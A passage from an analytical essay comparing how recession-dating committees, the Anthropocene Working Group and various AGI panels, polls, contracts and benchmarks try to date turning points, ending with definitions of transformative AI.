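| First quarter of 2013 | Trough | October 1, 2015 | 31 | No US recession |
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | Peak | September 29, 2020 | 9 | 4 |
| Second quarter of 2020 | Trough | November 9, 2021 | 17 | 15 |

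On average, the euro area committee took about 12 months to announce a peak and 21 to announce a trough, compared with 7 and 15 for the NBER committee. The difference for troughs comes mostly from the doubtful recovery after 2013.

During the pandemic, the two committees applied the same definition but reached their decisions at different times. In April 2020 the euro area committee thought the collapse might be too brief to count as a recession. It considered treating it as an interruption in a "double-peak" expansion and put off the decision until it had more data. The NBER committee decided in June that the downturn was deep and widespread enough to count, even if it was brief. By September the euro area committee had figures for a second quarter of sharp decline, which made the downturn long enough as well as deep enough.

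The Euro Area Business Cycle Dating Committee's *Euro area entered recession in 2020Q1* (2020) dates the quarterly peak to the fourth quarter of 2019 but says the monthly peak was probably February 2020. The NBER committee had chosen the same month and quarter for the United States.

### Announcing that nothing has changed

The Euro Area Business Cycle Dating Committee has also improved on the NBER committee's practice. Since October 2013 it has published its findings after every meeting, whether or not it dates a turning point. It explains that a decision not to date is as informative as a decision to date. Since 2019 its mandate has included comments on the state of the economy every spring and fall, which the NBER committee does not provide.

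These statements separate two easily confused answers, one of which is "not yet decided". In March 2021 the committee's members said the data did not show whether the pandemic recession had ended. The charts published with the findings marked the status of every quarter since the last official turning point as provisional (Euro Area Business Cycle Dating Committee, 2021). In November the members dated the trough to the second quarter of 2020. GDP had fallen again in the last quarter of 2020 and the first of 2021, but they judged both declines to be part of an unsteady expansion.

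The Euro Area Business Cycle Dating Committee has also decided against calling a recession. By the summer of 2023, two quarters of very slightly negative growth had led to talk of one. The committee replied that when normal growth is close to zero, tiny declines will occur regularly and may not amount to recessions. Employment was growing, and unemployment was at a record low. GDP growth then slipped just below zero in the last two quarters of 2023. In March 2024 the committee stated that it did not label the period a recession, according to its *Latest News*. Its evidence included the output gap, a measure of economic slack that is close to what Romer and Romer want the NBER to use.

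The NBER committee said nothing in 2022 when Americans wanted a ruling on whether two weak quarters were a recession. In 2024, a European forecasting question could have resolved to No based on a statement published by the euro area committee. An AI dating committee would do well to publish such statements too.

### Who uses the dates

The European Central Bank (ECB) came to treat the CEPR chronology as the euro area's counterpart to NBER's without a law telling it to. The CEPR committee has therefore gained recognition from the institution that probably matters most to it, and much faster than NBER did.

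Specialists accept the committee's dates, but the general public seems to take little notice of them. EABCN's whole website had 32,110 views in the year to September 2025, although researchers can get the dates elsewhere. The press still talks about recessions after two quarters of falling GDP. The 2020 statement gives the length of the previous expansion as 31 quarters, but its own dates make it 27, and the mistake is still in the copy on the website.

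### A proposal for a new epoch

Geologists divide the Earth's history into named units. The present epoch, the Holocene, began about 11,700 years ago, after the last glaciation. In 2001 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen proposed that human activity had ended the Holocene's stable conditions and begun a new interval, which he called the Anthropocene.

The International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS) has the final say over the official time scale. The International Commission on Stratigraphy (ICS) and, for the most recent period, the Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy rank below it. In 2009 the subcommission's chair, Philip Gibbard, started the Anthropocene Working Group. IUGS's *The Anthropocene* describes the group's task as examining the geological record and deciding whether it justified a new unit, and of what rank. The group could only make a proposal, and the three bodies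 above it had to approve any change.

The group grew to more than 30 members, including archaeologists, humanities scholars and lawyers. In 2016 a majority voted that the Anthropocene was geologically real. By 2018 the ICS leadership was worried that the group still had no formal proposal and asked it to work on nothing else. The leadership and the group agreed that only the group's geoscientists could vote on the text of the proposal. The group submitted the proposal in late October 2023.

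The Anthropocene Working Group proposed an epoch that began around 1950. A new epoch needs a "golden spike", a level at one reference site that marks its start worldwide. The site is usually an outcrop of rock, but the group chose the bed of Crawford Lake in Ontario, where mud settles in yearly layers. Plutonium rises sharply in the layer from 1952, when tests of thermonuclear bombs began, and researchers have found the same rise in deposits around the world.

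The group chose plutonium as the marker, but its press statement, reproduced in *Anti-Anthropocene vote is 'null and void'* (Angus, 2024), lists more than 100 lasting signals, including microplastics, fly ash and pesticide residues. Most of them increase sharply in the mid-twentieth century, together with population, industry and global trade.

### The vote and the complaints

The subcommission voted between February 1 and March 4, 2024. IUGS reports 4 votes in favor, 12 against and 3 abstentions, while the Botanical Institute of Barcelona (2024) reports 2 abstentions. The ICS executive accepted the vote as valid, with support from 15 of the 17 subcommission chairs. IUGS confirmed the rejection on March 20. Climate & Capitalism's *Top geology body denies appeal, rejects Anthropocene proposal* (2024) reported that there was no further appeal.

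The subcommission's own chair, Jan Zalasiewicz, called the vote "null and void". He had led the working group for years, so he and the second vice-chair, Martin Head, had stepped aside from moderating the discussion because of a possible conflict of interest. His report, which Angus also reproduces on a site that openly favors the proposal, makes several complaints:

- **Eligibility.** ICS rules take away a member's vote after 12 years. By his count, 11 of the 16 people who voted for or against had served longer, which also left the vote without the required quorum of 60 percent.
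- **Time.** The working group had too little time to answer questions, and the organizers did not let it revise its proposal after the discussion.
- **A delayed report.** IUGS's own ethics commission found that the working group had received unfair treatment and recommended suspending the vote. The IUGS president had this report on January 19, but Zalasiewicz received it only on March 5, after the result was out.
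- **Prejudgment.** Several senior members announced how they would vote before any real discussion.

IUGS replied that the organizers had followed the rules strictly and extended the discussion by about a month, and that scientists had been debating the details for years. This is a fair answer to the complaint about time. But IUGS does not mention the 12-year limit in its account, and that complaint is the easiest to check. If Zalasiewicz counted correctly, only five valid votes remained, and in principle all four supporters could have been among them.

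The proposal might still have failed if the vote had been repeated. Gibbard told Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, that ICS would probably have stopped it even if the subcommission had passed it. But he opposed the proposal and voted on it, so his opinion is weak evidence.

The NBER committee could not have had this dispute, because its members have no fixed terms. Under a 12-year limit, Robert Hall would have lost his vote in 1990, before most of the committee's announcements. Written rules protect a dating body from some suspicions, but they also give the losing side grounds for an appeal, and a body that adopts them has to follow them exactly.

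### Too recent to date

Few opponents doubted that humans have transformed the planet. Renato de Almeida, a geologist at the University of São Paulo, told Eos that everything people say about the human impact is true and that the problem is "calling it an epoch". The objections fall into three groups, and a person can accept any one without the others.

Some geologists think it is too early to judge the proposed Anthropocene epoch. It is shorter than a human lifetime, while other units span thousands or millions of years. The Brazilian paleontologist Fernanda Quaglio called 80 years a drop in the ocean. De Almeida added that the plants and animals of the Holocene are still here and that geologists cannot know what will follow. Gibbard said that geologists deal only with the past.

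The working group answered that the Earth has already left the Holocene's stable conditions and cannot return to them. The group in effect applied the same test as both recession committees, which ask whether a reversal would cancel the change. If the group is right, no later event could reduce the last 70 years to a brief disturbance within the Holocene.

But the claim that the changes are irreversible is partly a prediction, even if there are good physical reasons for it. The recession committees refuse to count predictions as evidence. Geologists who apply the same standard have a reason to wait, though none of those quoted said how long a wait would be enough.

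### No single start

Other critics accept that the change is large enough but deny that it began around 1950. People had already altered landscapes through early farming, the colonization of the Americas and the Industrial Revolution, and these effects reached different regions at different times. On this view, no single moment can represent the start, however long geologists wait.

The working group needs a level at which many signals increase sharply and which geologists can find everywhere. The plutonium layer meets both requirements well, even if people first affected the planet before 1952. Some such convention is unavoidable. The NBER committee also had to choose one month in 2009, although its series had turned in several different months.

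The American series turned within about six months of each other, so no choice among them could have been far wrong. But the possible starts of the Anthropocene are thousands of years apart, so the date depends less on the evidence than on what people mean by "Anthropocene". Two geologists could agree about every layer in Crawford Lake and still disagree about the start by several millennia.

### The wrong form, and the "event" alternative

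The last objection is to the official format, which requires a formal epoch to begin at the same instant everywhere, as fixed at a single site. A change that spreads unevenly does not fit, even if it is real and important. Gibbard also argued that an epoch is too grand a category, because other epochs are characterized by a series of features, whereas the proposal relied on one set of radioactive markers. His point about the markers is weak, because the group used plutonium to fix the boundary but offered more than 100 signals as evidence of the change.

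Gibbard and several colleagues would call the Anthropocene an event instead. Geologists use this word for great transformations such as the Cambrian Explosion, when animal life diversified rapidly, and the Great Oxygenation, when oxygen built up in the atmosphere between about 2.4 and 2.1 billion years ago. These events have no formal place on the time scale. An event needs no golden spike or vote and can begin at different times in different places, so the Anthropocene could include both early farming and hydrogen bombs.

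Head rejected this idea and insisted that the Anthropocene is not an event. He said its most substantial signals were the great increases in population, energy use and greenhouse gas emissions. Simon Turner, the working group's secretary, considered present conditions "very much post-Holocene", which implies that people have already crossed a boundary.

The event definition is probably a better description of a long and uneven change, but it can't settle when the change began because it sets no start date. If a forecaster in 1900 had bet that humans would transform the planet by 1960, nobody could use the event definition to tell whether the forecaster had won. Anyone who wants a date has to accept an arbitrary boundary.

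### What a new body can borrow

Both bodies relied on authority that others had built up, but in different ways. CEPR copied the NBER's method. Economists already knew what a list of recession dates was for, so the new committee only had to apply a familiar approach to new data with reasonable care. It could change the definition of a recession as it learned.

The working group instead tried to add the Anthropocene to an existing official scale. Approval would have made its date authoritative at once, but the proposal had to meet requirements that geologists had designed for much older changes, and it needed the votes of people the group had not chosen.

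IUGS kept the Anthropocene off the geologic time scale, but it and ICS expect scientists, politicians and the public to keep using the term. De Almeida recalled that the Quaternary, the period that includes the Holocene, was formally approved only in 2009, decades after geologists had adopted it. The official bodies also lost some goodwill over the rejection. The University of Vienna's *Statement on the IUGS Anthropocene Decision* accused the leading geological organizations of negating evidence of the human impact on the Earth.

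### Changes that recur and changes that happen once

A body that dates recurring events can compare each new case with earlier ones. In 2003 the euro area committee compared GDP since 2001 with GDP after the 1980 peak. The paths were somewhat similar, but employment had fallen in the 1980s and was still growing this time, which helped the committee decide against declaring a recession. The Anthropocene Working Group could not make this kind of comparison because there had been no earlier Anthropocene.

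Recurring events such as recessions also end. The trough and recovery come within a few years, so the members can see the whole episode before their decision becomes hard to reverse. They can also improve their rules between cases, as the euro area committee did with the country requirement. A one-off change may never end, so nobody can see the whole of it, and a body that chooses its definition for a single case will almost certainly know what result the definition will produce.

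One-off changes can still be dated. The Holocene also began only once, and geologists have dated its start, but they had more than 11,000 years of later deposits to show that the change had lasted. Long hindsight can therefore partly replace repetition. An AI milestone would not need such a long wait, because its effects could show up in economic statistics within years, but a committee would still need to say in advance how many years it would wait.

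The committee would also do better to vote separately on whether the change has happened and on when it began. In 2008 the NBER's members agreed that there was a recession before they looked for the month it began. The Quaternary subcommission voted on the new epoch, its starting date and its marker as one proposal. A geologist who believed in the Anthropocene but thought it started with farming could not say so on the ballot, and a No from that geologist looked the same as a No from someone who thought nothing had changed.

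## Attempts to settle whether artificial general intelligence exists

A committee can't date the start of a change until its members agree that it happened, and people still disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work, but definitions differ so much that two experts can study the same system and disagree about whether it qualifies. OpenAI and Microsoft tried to settle the question by contract, and a research institute asks a panel of experts. In September 2026, much of the argument was about a benchmark score.

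### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI published a Charter in 2018 that defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and supplied computing infrastructure in exchange for access to its technology, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. Under the deal, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, followed this clause through seven years of public statements.

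The public did not see the contract's definition until 2026, when the document became an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, in The Verge, quotes a definition almost identical to the Charter's. The contract's wording would have been a poor basis for a ruling, because a judge would have had to decide whether "most" work means most jobs or most of the value produced, which humans the system has to outperform, and how much supervision it may have.

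The companies later reportedly added a profit threshold. In December 2024, the news site The Information described an agreement from the previous year under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as an addition to the Charter's definition. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029.

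A profit test doesn't measure intelligence, although it looks easier to apply than a test that does. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular but narrow product, and a general system could earn much less if competitors sold similar ones cheaply. The reported wording also required only that the systems be able to generate the profits. The companies could have argued for years about what a system might earn, whereas an accountant can check profits already earned.

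### The expert panel that apparently never sat

On October 28, 2025, the companies announced a new agreement under which an "independent expert panel" would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Several important terms depended on the panel's decision. The table compares those terms with the ones that replaced them six months later.

| Term | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 agreement |
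|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue that OpenAI pays to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
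| Access to OpenAI's models for outside developers | Only through Microsoft's Azure cloud until AGI, except for US national security customers | Through any cloud |

OpenAI had reasons to want an early verification of AGI, which would have ended its payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive rights. Microsoft had reasons to want a late one, although it owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and would have gained from anything that raised OpenAI's value. Neither company could credibly rule on AGI alone under these terms, so it made sense to have outsiders decide.

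The companies disclosed almost nothing else about the panel. The joint statement does not specify the panel's members, who would choose them, what criteria they would use, how they would vote or whether the losing side could appeal. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, published in The Verge the next day, reported that OpenAI declined to add any details about how it would pick the panel. A week later, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* complained that the companies with the most money at stake were still making the decision.

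The Decoder also noted that neither chief executive seemed to believe in the milestone. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had said in February that claiming an AGI milestone for one's own company was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". OpenAI had written in March that it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, any date for AGI is partly a convention, like a date for the Anthropocene. Such a convention can still work, but only if the parties choose it before they need it.

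In a second joint statement, OpenAI (2026) said on February 27 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but again did not describe them. The companies then renegotiated, and Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27 that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", without mentioning AGI or the panel. Willison inferred from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported its removal, and *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, added that no independent panel remained to declare AGI.

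The panel was part of the deal for six months. Neither company announced any members, and OpenAI never publicly declared AGI, so the panel almost certainly never met. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the companies reopened the deal because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, not because they had failed to agree on what AGI is. The panel's end therefore does not prove that such a panel couldn't work. Other contracts may still depend on AGI. The Daily Star reports that Amazon's own investment in OpenAI could depend on a stock market listing or on AGI.

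Even with good members and published criteria, the panel would have been a poor model for a dating committee. It could act only after OpenAI made a declaration, so it could not have considered a third party's claim that AGI had already arrived. It also had no reason to look for a past date, because Microsoft's rights would have changed when the panel verified AGI, however long the system had existed. The NBER committee starts its own inquiries and sets dates in hindsight.

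### A poll of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work in the AI industry. In the spring of 2026, FRI asked them how likely it is that most of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 80 percent. The median forecast for the year this would happen, assuming it does, was 2050.

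FRI's definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Charter requires it to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, without specifying how skilled those humans are. A system could therefore qualify under the Charter years before it meets FRI's definition, for example by outperforming the average worker in 70 percent of office jobs.

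These results do not show that experts expect AGI in 2050. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at only about 40 percent (half of 80 percent), and would consider agreement more likely than not only some years later. The answers are also forecasts of what other experts will think. Someone who believes that AGI will arrive in 2040 but expects colleagues to resist the conclusion for a decade could answer 2050.

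The main difference between a poll and a dating committee is that the poll dates AGI to when most panelists believe it exists, while the committee looks back to determine when it first existed. Suppose a system first meets FRI's definition in 2040, but the share of panelists who think AGI exists is 30 percent in 2041 and doesn't pass 50 percent until 2043. The poll would give 2043. A dating committee that met in 2043 would review the evidence and choose 2040. Similarly, a poll of the NBER committee's members in the spring of 2008 might have found no majority who thought the economy was in recession, even though the recession had already begun.

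The share of panelists who say that AGI exists could also pass 50 percent after an impressive launch, then fall back once people have used the system for a year. FRI's question would then need a rule about whether one reading above 50 percent is enough. A dating committee would wait until its members thought their decision would last. Many of today's panelists will also have retired by 2050, so the result may depend on who replaces them.

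But the poll has some advantages over the panel that OpenAI and Microsoft planned. No company has to declare anything before the experts can answer, and no single expert has much influence over the result. A majority "no" also makes clear that most of the experts think AGI does not yet exist. FRI could bring the poll closer to dating by asking everyone who says yes what year AGI first existed. The median year would be a date in hindsight, and repeating the survey would show whether it was stable.

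### Fixed criteria on Metaculus

A forecasting question can instead list in advance what a system has to do. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) requires one unified system that can do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who can send it text, images and audio try to tell it from a person;
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, when someone connects it to suitable robotic hardware;
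- answer at least 75 percent of the questions correctly in every subject of a large multiple-choice exam, and 90 percent on average;
- solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

These criteria are far more specific than FRI's, but the question still provides for disputes. A committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author can rule by majority vote that a system qualifies. The date is the day somebody first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the judgment that it qualifies comes later. The question resembles the NBER's procedure more than the contract or the poll does, in that a small group can rule afterward and assign an earlier date.

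The drawback is that the list reflects what seemed hard in 2020. AI models now do very well on written exams and programming problems, so the answer probably depends on the other two tests, the Turing test and the model car. A system that could replace most office workers might fail because it cannot handle the car's small parts, yet satisfy FRI's definition, which leaves out physical work. Another system might pass all four tests and still be unable to run an accounting department for a week. Metaculus would then record that general AI had arrived, even though most of FRI's panelists would disagree.

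The NBER committee could replace its indicators as better ones became available, but changing the criteria of a forecasting question is unfair to people who have already staked money or reputation on their forecasts.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told a news conference that people looking back in a couple of years will say AGI was created "about this time", and perhaps that it was this model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* treats the remark as a claim by the company, but Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI did not make the claim formally in its launch materials.

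Brockman was predicting what people would conclude in hindsight, which is the kind of question a dating committee would answer. Nobody has that job, so in two years he and his critics will both be able to claim they were right. If the October 2025 contract had still been in force, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel, and OpenAI would have had to defend it against a partner with a great deal to lose. The companies had dropped the clause four months earlier, so the remark had no effect on their agreement.

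Most of the disputed evidence on Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The test gives an AI system a simple game it has never seen, without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve essentially all of the games.

ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on launch day, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, from tests of the same model with different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls, among other things, what the model can remember from one move to the next. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 percent with this harness, at a cost of $26,000. It scored 99.9 percent with a "Provider Adapter" harness, which let it keep its own internal reasoning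 between moves. Business Standard writes that the standard test strips out the memory after every move, but this is slightly overstated because the notes remain.

Which of Astra's scores to use depends on the question, though the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, implies that the higher score, 99.9 percent, should not count. The Standard harness treats models from different companies alike, so its score of 62.7 percent is the right one for comparing Astra with its rivals. But whether AGI exists is a question about what some system can do, and keeping track of one's own reasoning is an ordinary part of solving a problem. If OpenAI's customers can use the same memory features, 99.9 percent is probably the better measure of the system's ability on these games. If the setup works well only on this test, the lower figure is safer.

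A dating committee would have to settle such matters before it saw the scores. Otherwise its members could choose the harness that supported their conclusion, as critics might say the NBER committee did with indicators in 2001 and 2008. The dating committee would also have to wait for corrections. Three days after the launch, Constantin reported that ARC Prize had already revised five of its metrics.

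With the higher-scoring setup, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96 percent of the levels, according to Business Standard. Live Science reports an average of 51.7 percent fewer moves per level. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called it the best model ARC Prize had ever tested.

ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, explaining that a near-perfect score is not proof because the games are closed and follow fixed rules, while the real world is open-ended. This is strong testimony, since a test's creators would gain attention if passing it meant AGI. A low score can count as evidence that a system is not generally intelligent, but a perfect score does not establish that it is. No single test of this sort can therefore settle when AGI arrived.

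The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's claims, also accepted that Astra was a real advance. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written on the evening of the launch, Marcus (2026) claimed some vindication because the model builds explicit symbolic descriptions of each game, an approach he has recommended for years. He questioned how far this ability extends, and expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks and the best results in fields where a computer can check the answer. He added that outsiders knew little about how the system works, and that OpenAI had given early access to enthusiasts but not skeptics.

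OpenAI's other results bear more directly on its own definition of AGI. Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, up from 65.7 percent for the company's previous model, and it took 40 minutes per task instead of 75. It scored 59.3 percent on realistic office tasks and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step workflows. Business Standard concludes that Astra comes closer than earlier OpenAI models to the autonomy the Charter requires. These scores are hard to interpret without human scores on the same tasks, but a system that fails on more than half of AutomationBench's workflows has not obviously outperformed humans at most economically valuable work.

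The two sides disagree little about what Astra did. Brockman and Marcus could accept every score and still disagree about AGI, because Brockman thinks the remaining failures are minor and Marcus thinks they show what is missing. More tests would help if they measured performance in ordinary jobs over months, but a slightly higher score on ARC-AGI-3 would not.

### A procedure for judging AGI claims

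The same thing happened in 2023, when researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) says people largely agreed about what the model did but argued about whether it counted as AGI. The preprint proposes a procedure called DAF-AGI for judging whether a definition of AGI is clear enough to support a public ruling. It does not offer a new definition.

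The procedure starts by scoring a definition as low, partial or high on each of five criteria. The table gives the scores for the popular definition, that a system is AGI if it matches or beats people at cognitive tasks, and for the one in OpenAI's Charter.

| Criterion | Beats people at cognitive tasks | OpenAI's Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Can people turn the definition into a test and agree on the result? | Partial | Partial |
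| Does it require ability across many different fields, fixed in advance? | Low | Partial |
| Does it state whether the system must set its own goals? | Low | Partial |
| Does it specify whom or what to compare the system with? | Low | Partial |
| Does the rule keep the same meaning over time? | Unstable | Partial |

The procedure does not add these scores up, because a total would hide where a definition is weak. A definition with a low score is badly suited to making rulings, but it may still describe intelligence correctly.

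The other half of DAF-AGI is an audit of who controls the definition. It covers who wrote the definition, who benefits from the answer, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the definition. The October 2025 contract would do badly on this audit. The two companies wrote the terms, both had billions of dollars at stake in the answer, and nobody outside knew who would certify it or whether anyone could appeal. The companies then changed the terms in private and announced the result.

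Aguilera Briones applies the procedure to the strong claim that current generative AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The preprint groups definitions of AGI into five families by what they measure, and also presents the view that the term is too poorly defined for a yes-or-no answer.

- **Task performance.** The claim passes, because the person making it can choose the tasks.
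- **Economic substitution.** The answer is unclear without evidence that AI is replacing workers. The Charter belongs here, and so do the definitions in surveys on the full automation of labor.
- **Levels of capability.** The claim fails. Google DeepMind's scale, for instance, puts frontier language models on its first rung, "Emerging AGI", and no public system had reached the "Competent" level that matches most people's idea of AGI.
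- **Psychological testing.** The claim fails, because the models' abilities are uneven. They do well where knowledge matters and very badly at storing long-term memories.
- **Learning efficiency.** The claim fails. This family judges a system by how quickly it learns unfamiliar tasks, and the ARC-AGI tests are its main instrument. The best entry in the 2025 competition reached only 24 percent on problems that people find easy.

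The trial relies on sources from 2024 and 2025, and Astra has made at least the last of these results out of date. A new trial might find that Astra passes on learning efficiency, or that ARC Prize's own caution rules it out even there. Either way, the list shows that anyone asking whether AGI exists has to say which family the question belongs to. The preprint treats the families as measures of different things, so averaging their results would not give a better estimate of the date.

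The procedure has barely been tested. The preprint's author chose the definitions, scored them and ran the only trial, and acknowledges that other people still need to apply the procedure and compare their scores. DAF-AGI judges definitions by whether they can support a public verdict, but a government that wanted early warning of dangerous systems might reasonably prefer a definition that sometimes gives false alarms.

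The NBER committee would not do especially well on every criterion either, because its definition has no thresholds and nobody can appeal its decisions. It does well on conflicts of interest, since its members are not paid more for choosing one date over another. A new body for AI would need clearer rules because it would lack the committee's long record.

Aguilera Briones wants public institutions to be able to challenge, certify and revise definitions of AGI that companies have written, and warns that a national government could capture a definition as easily as a company can. But the proposal includes neither a committee nor a waiting period before rulings. No one seems to have published a plan for a standing body to date AI milestones in hindsight. Anyone who wants such a body would have to combine parts of these attempts, such as outside judges with no stake in the answer, a regular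 vote on whether AGI exists yet, and a rule for assigning the date afterward.

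## A trial application: dating transformative AI

Transformative AI should be easier to date than AGI, because the term describes AI's effects on the world and leaves open whether any system is truly intelligent. A committee could avoid the argument over Astra's scores, but it would still have to decide how large a change must be to qualify, whether AI caused it, and which point in a long process counts as the arrival.

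### What each definition asks a committee to observe

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, uses the term to decide which AI work to fund. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined the term by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He admitted that this leaves a lot to judgment, so he added a second definition to help people judge later whether such AI had been developed. AI qualifies if it fits any of three descriptions:

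- It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that later "becomes widely credited" as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, for example as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

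The phrase about credit means people can apply the definition only in hindsight. Nobody could apply it to an AI scientist on the day a company switched the system on, because the system would not yet have developed technology that changed the world.

Fixing the list of tasks at 2016 also keeps the test from shifting as people's work changes. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) point out in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that machines have probably taken over more than 80 percent of the tasks people did in 1800. A test based on the share of "human tasks" that AI can do therefore means little unless those tasks are defined as the ones a particular group of people did at a particular time.

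The comparison with the industrial revolution sets a very high threshold. Muehlhauser complains in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who read the definition imagine something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. A committee using this definition would need long data series of the same kind.

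Other definitions set a numerical threshold. The 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues mentions 30 percent annual growth in real output, about ten times the average of the industrial age. The published version, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal 2025), requires productivity growth of at least three to five times its historical rate, according to the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Forecasters have also used 15 percent output growth. These thresholds are so far apart that a boom could meet one and miss the others.

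In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an essay from 2023, Matthew Barnett dates transformative AI to the first year after 2022 that meets any of three conditions:

- World output is more than 30 percent above its highest previous yearly level.
- World energy consumption is more than 30 percent above its highest previous yearly level.
- Fewer than one billion people are alive.

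The energy condition covers a transformation that GDP statistics badly mismeasure, and the population condition covers a catastrophe. Because output and energy use have to exceed their previous peaks, a rebound from a slump cannot meet the conditions by itself. But growth of 20 percent a year would never meet the output condition, even though it would make the world economy about six times as large in a decade.

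None of these conditions mentions AI. Under a literal reading, a nuclear war with fewer than a billion survivors would count as the arrival of transformative AI. The NBER committee can date a recession without saying what caused it, but a committee for AI would have to show that AI was responsible.

In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed a different milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, with the chips, robots, factories and power plants they need, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra thinks it could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Capable AI isn't enough by itself, because the systems might not survive if they depend on people to build and repair the power plants.

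A committee could not run that experiment, so it would have to go through the supply chain step by step, from quartz mines to chip factories, and ask whether the remaining human workers are replaceable. Cotra expects a period when people still do scattered jobs throughout the chain and nobody is sure how essential their work is.

| Definition | What the committee would observe |
|---|---|
| Transition comparable to the industrial revolution | Decades of data on income, health, energy and so on, plus evidence that AI was the cause |
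| AI able to do the tasks of most 2016 jobs | Tests on a fixed list of tasks, and the cost of using AI for them |
| Output or energy use 30 percent above any earlier year | One annual figure |
| Productivity growth three to five times its old rate | Several years of productivity data |
| Self-sufficient AI population | How far each step of the AI supply chain still depends on people |

### Capability, onset and threshold

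These definitions also refer to different moments, so a committee could reasonably give three dates for the same transformation:

- the capability date, when a sufficiently capable system first existed;
- the onset date, when its effects first appeared in statistics;
- the threshold date, when those effects passed a level set in advance.

Suppose a laboratory finishes such a system in 2031, productivity growth starts to rise in 2034, and world output first grows by 30 percent in 2041. A forecaster who predicted transformative AI by 2032 was right if the term refers to the system, but nine years too early if it refers to 30 percent growth.

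The limited supply of chips is a good reason to expect a gap. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that all the world's AI chips could perform about 10²² operations per second. A human brain may perform about 10¹⁵. Software as efficient as the brain could therefore have done the work of only about 10 million people, in a world with a labor force of roughly 3 billion. A new chip factory takes about three years to build. The stock of chips has grown a lot since 2023, but the reasoning still applies.

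Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* summarizes another reason, from the economist Ben Jones. Even with unlimited machine intelligence, somebody has to run physical experiments, obtain regulatory approval and persuade people to adopt the results. Planned Obsolescence is more optimistic and expects such obstacles to delay widespread adoption by no more than a couple of years, at least within the AI industry.

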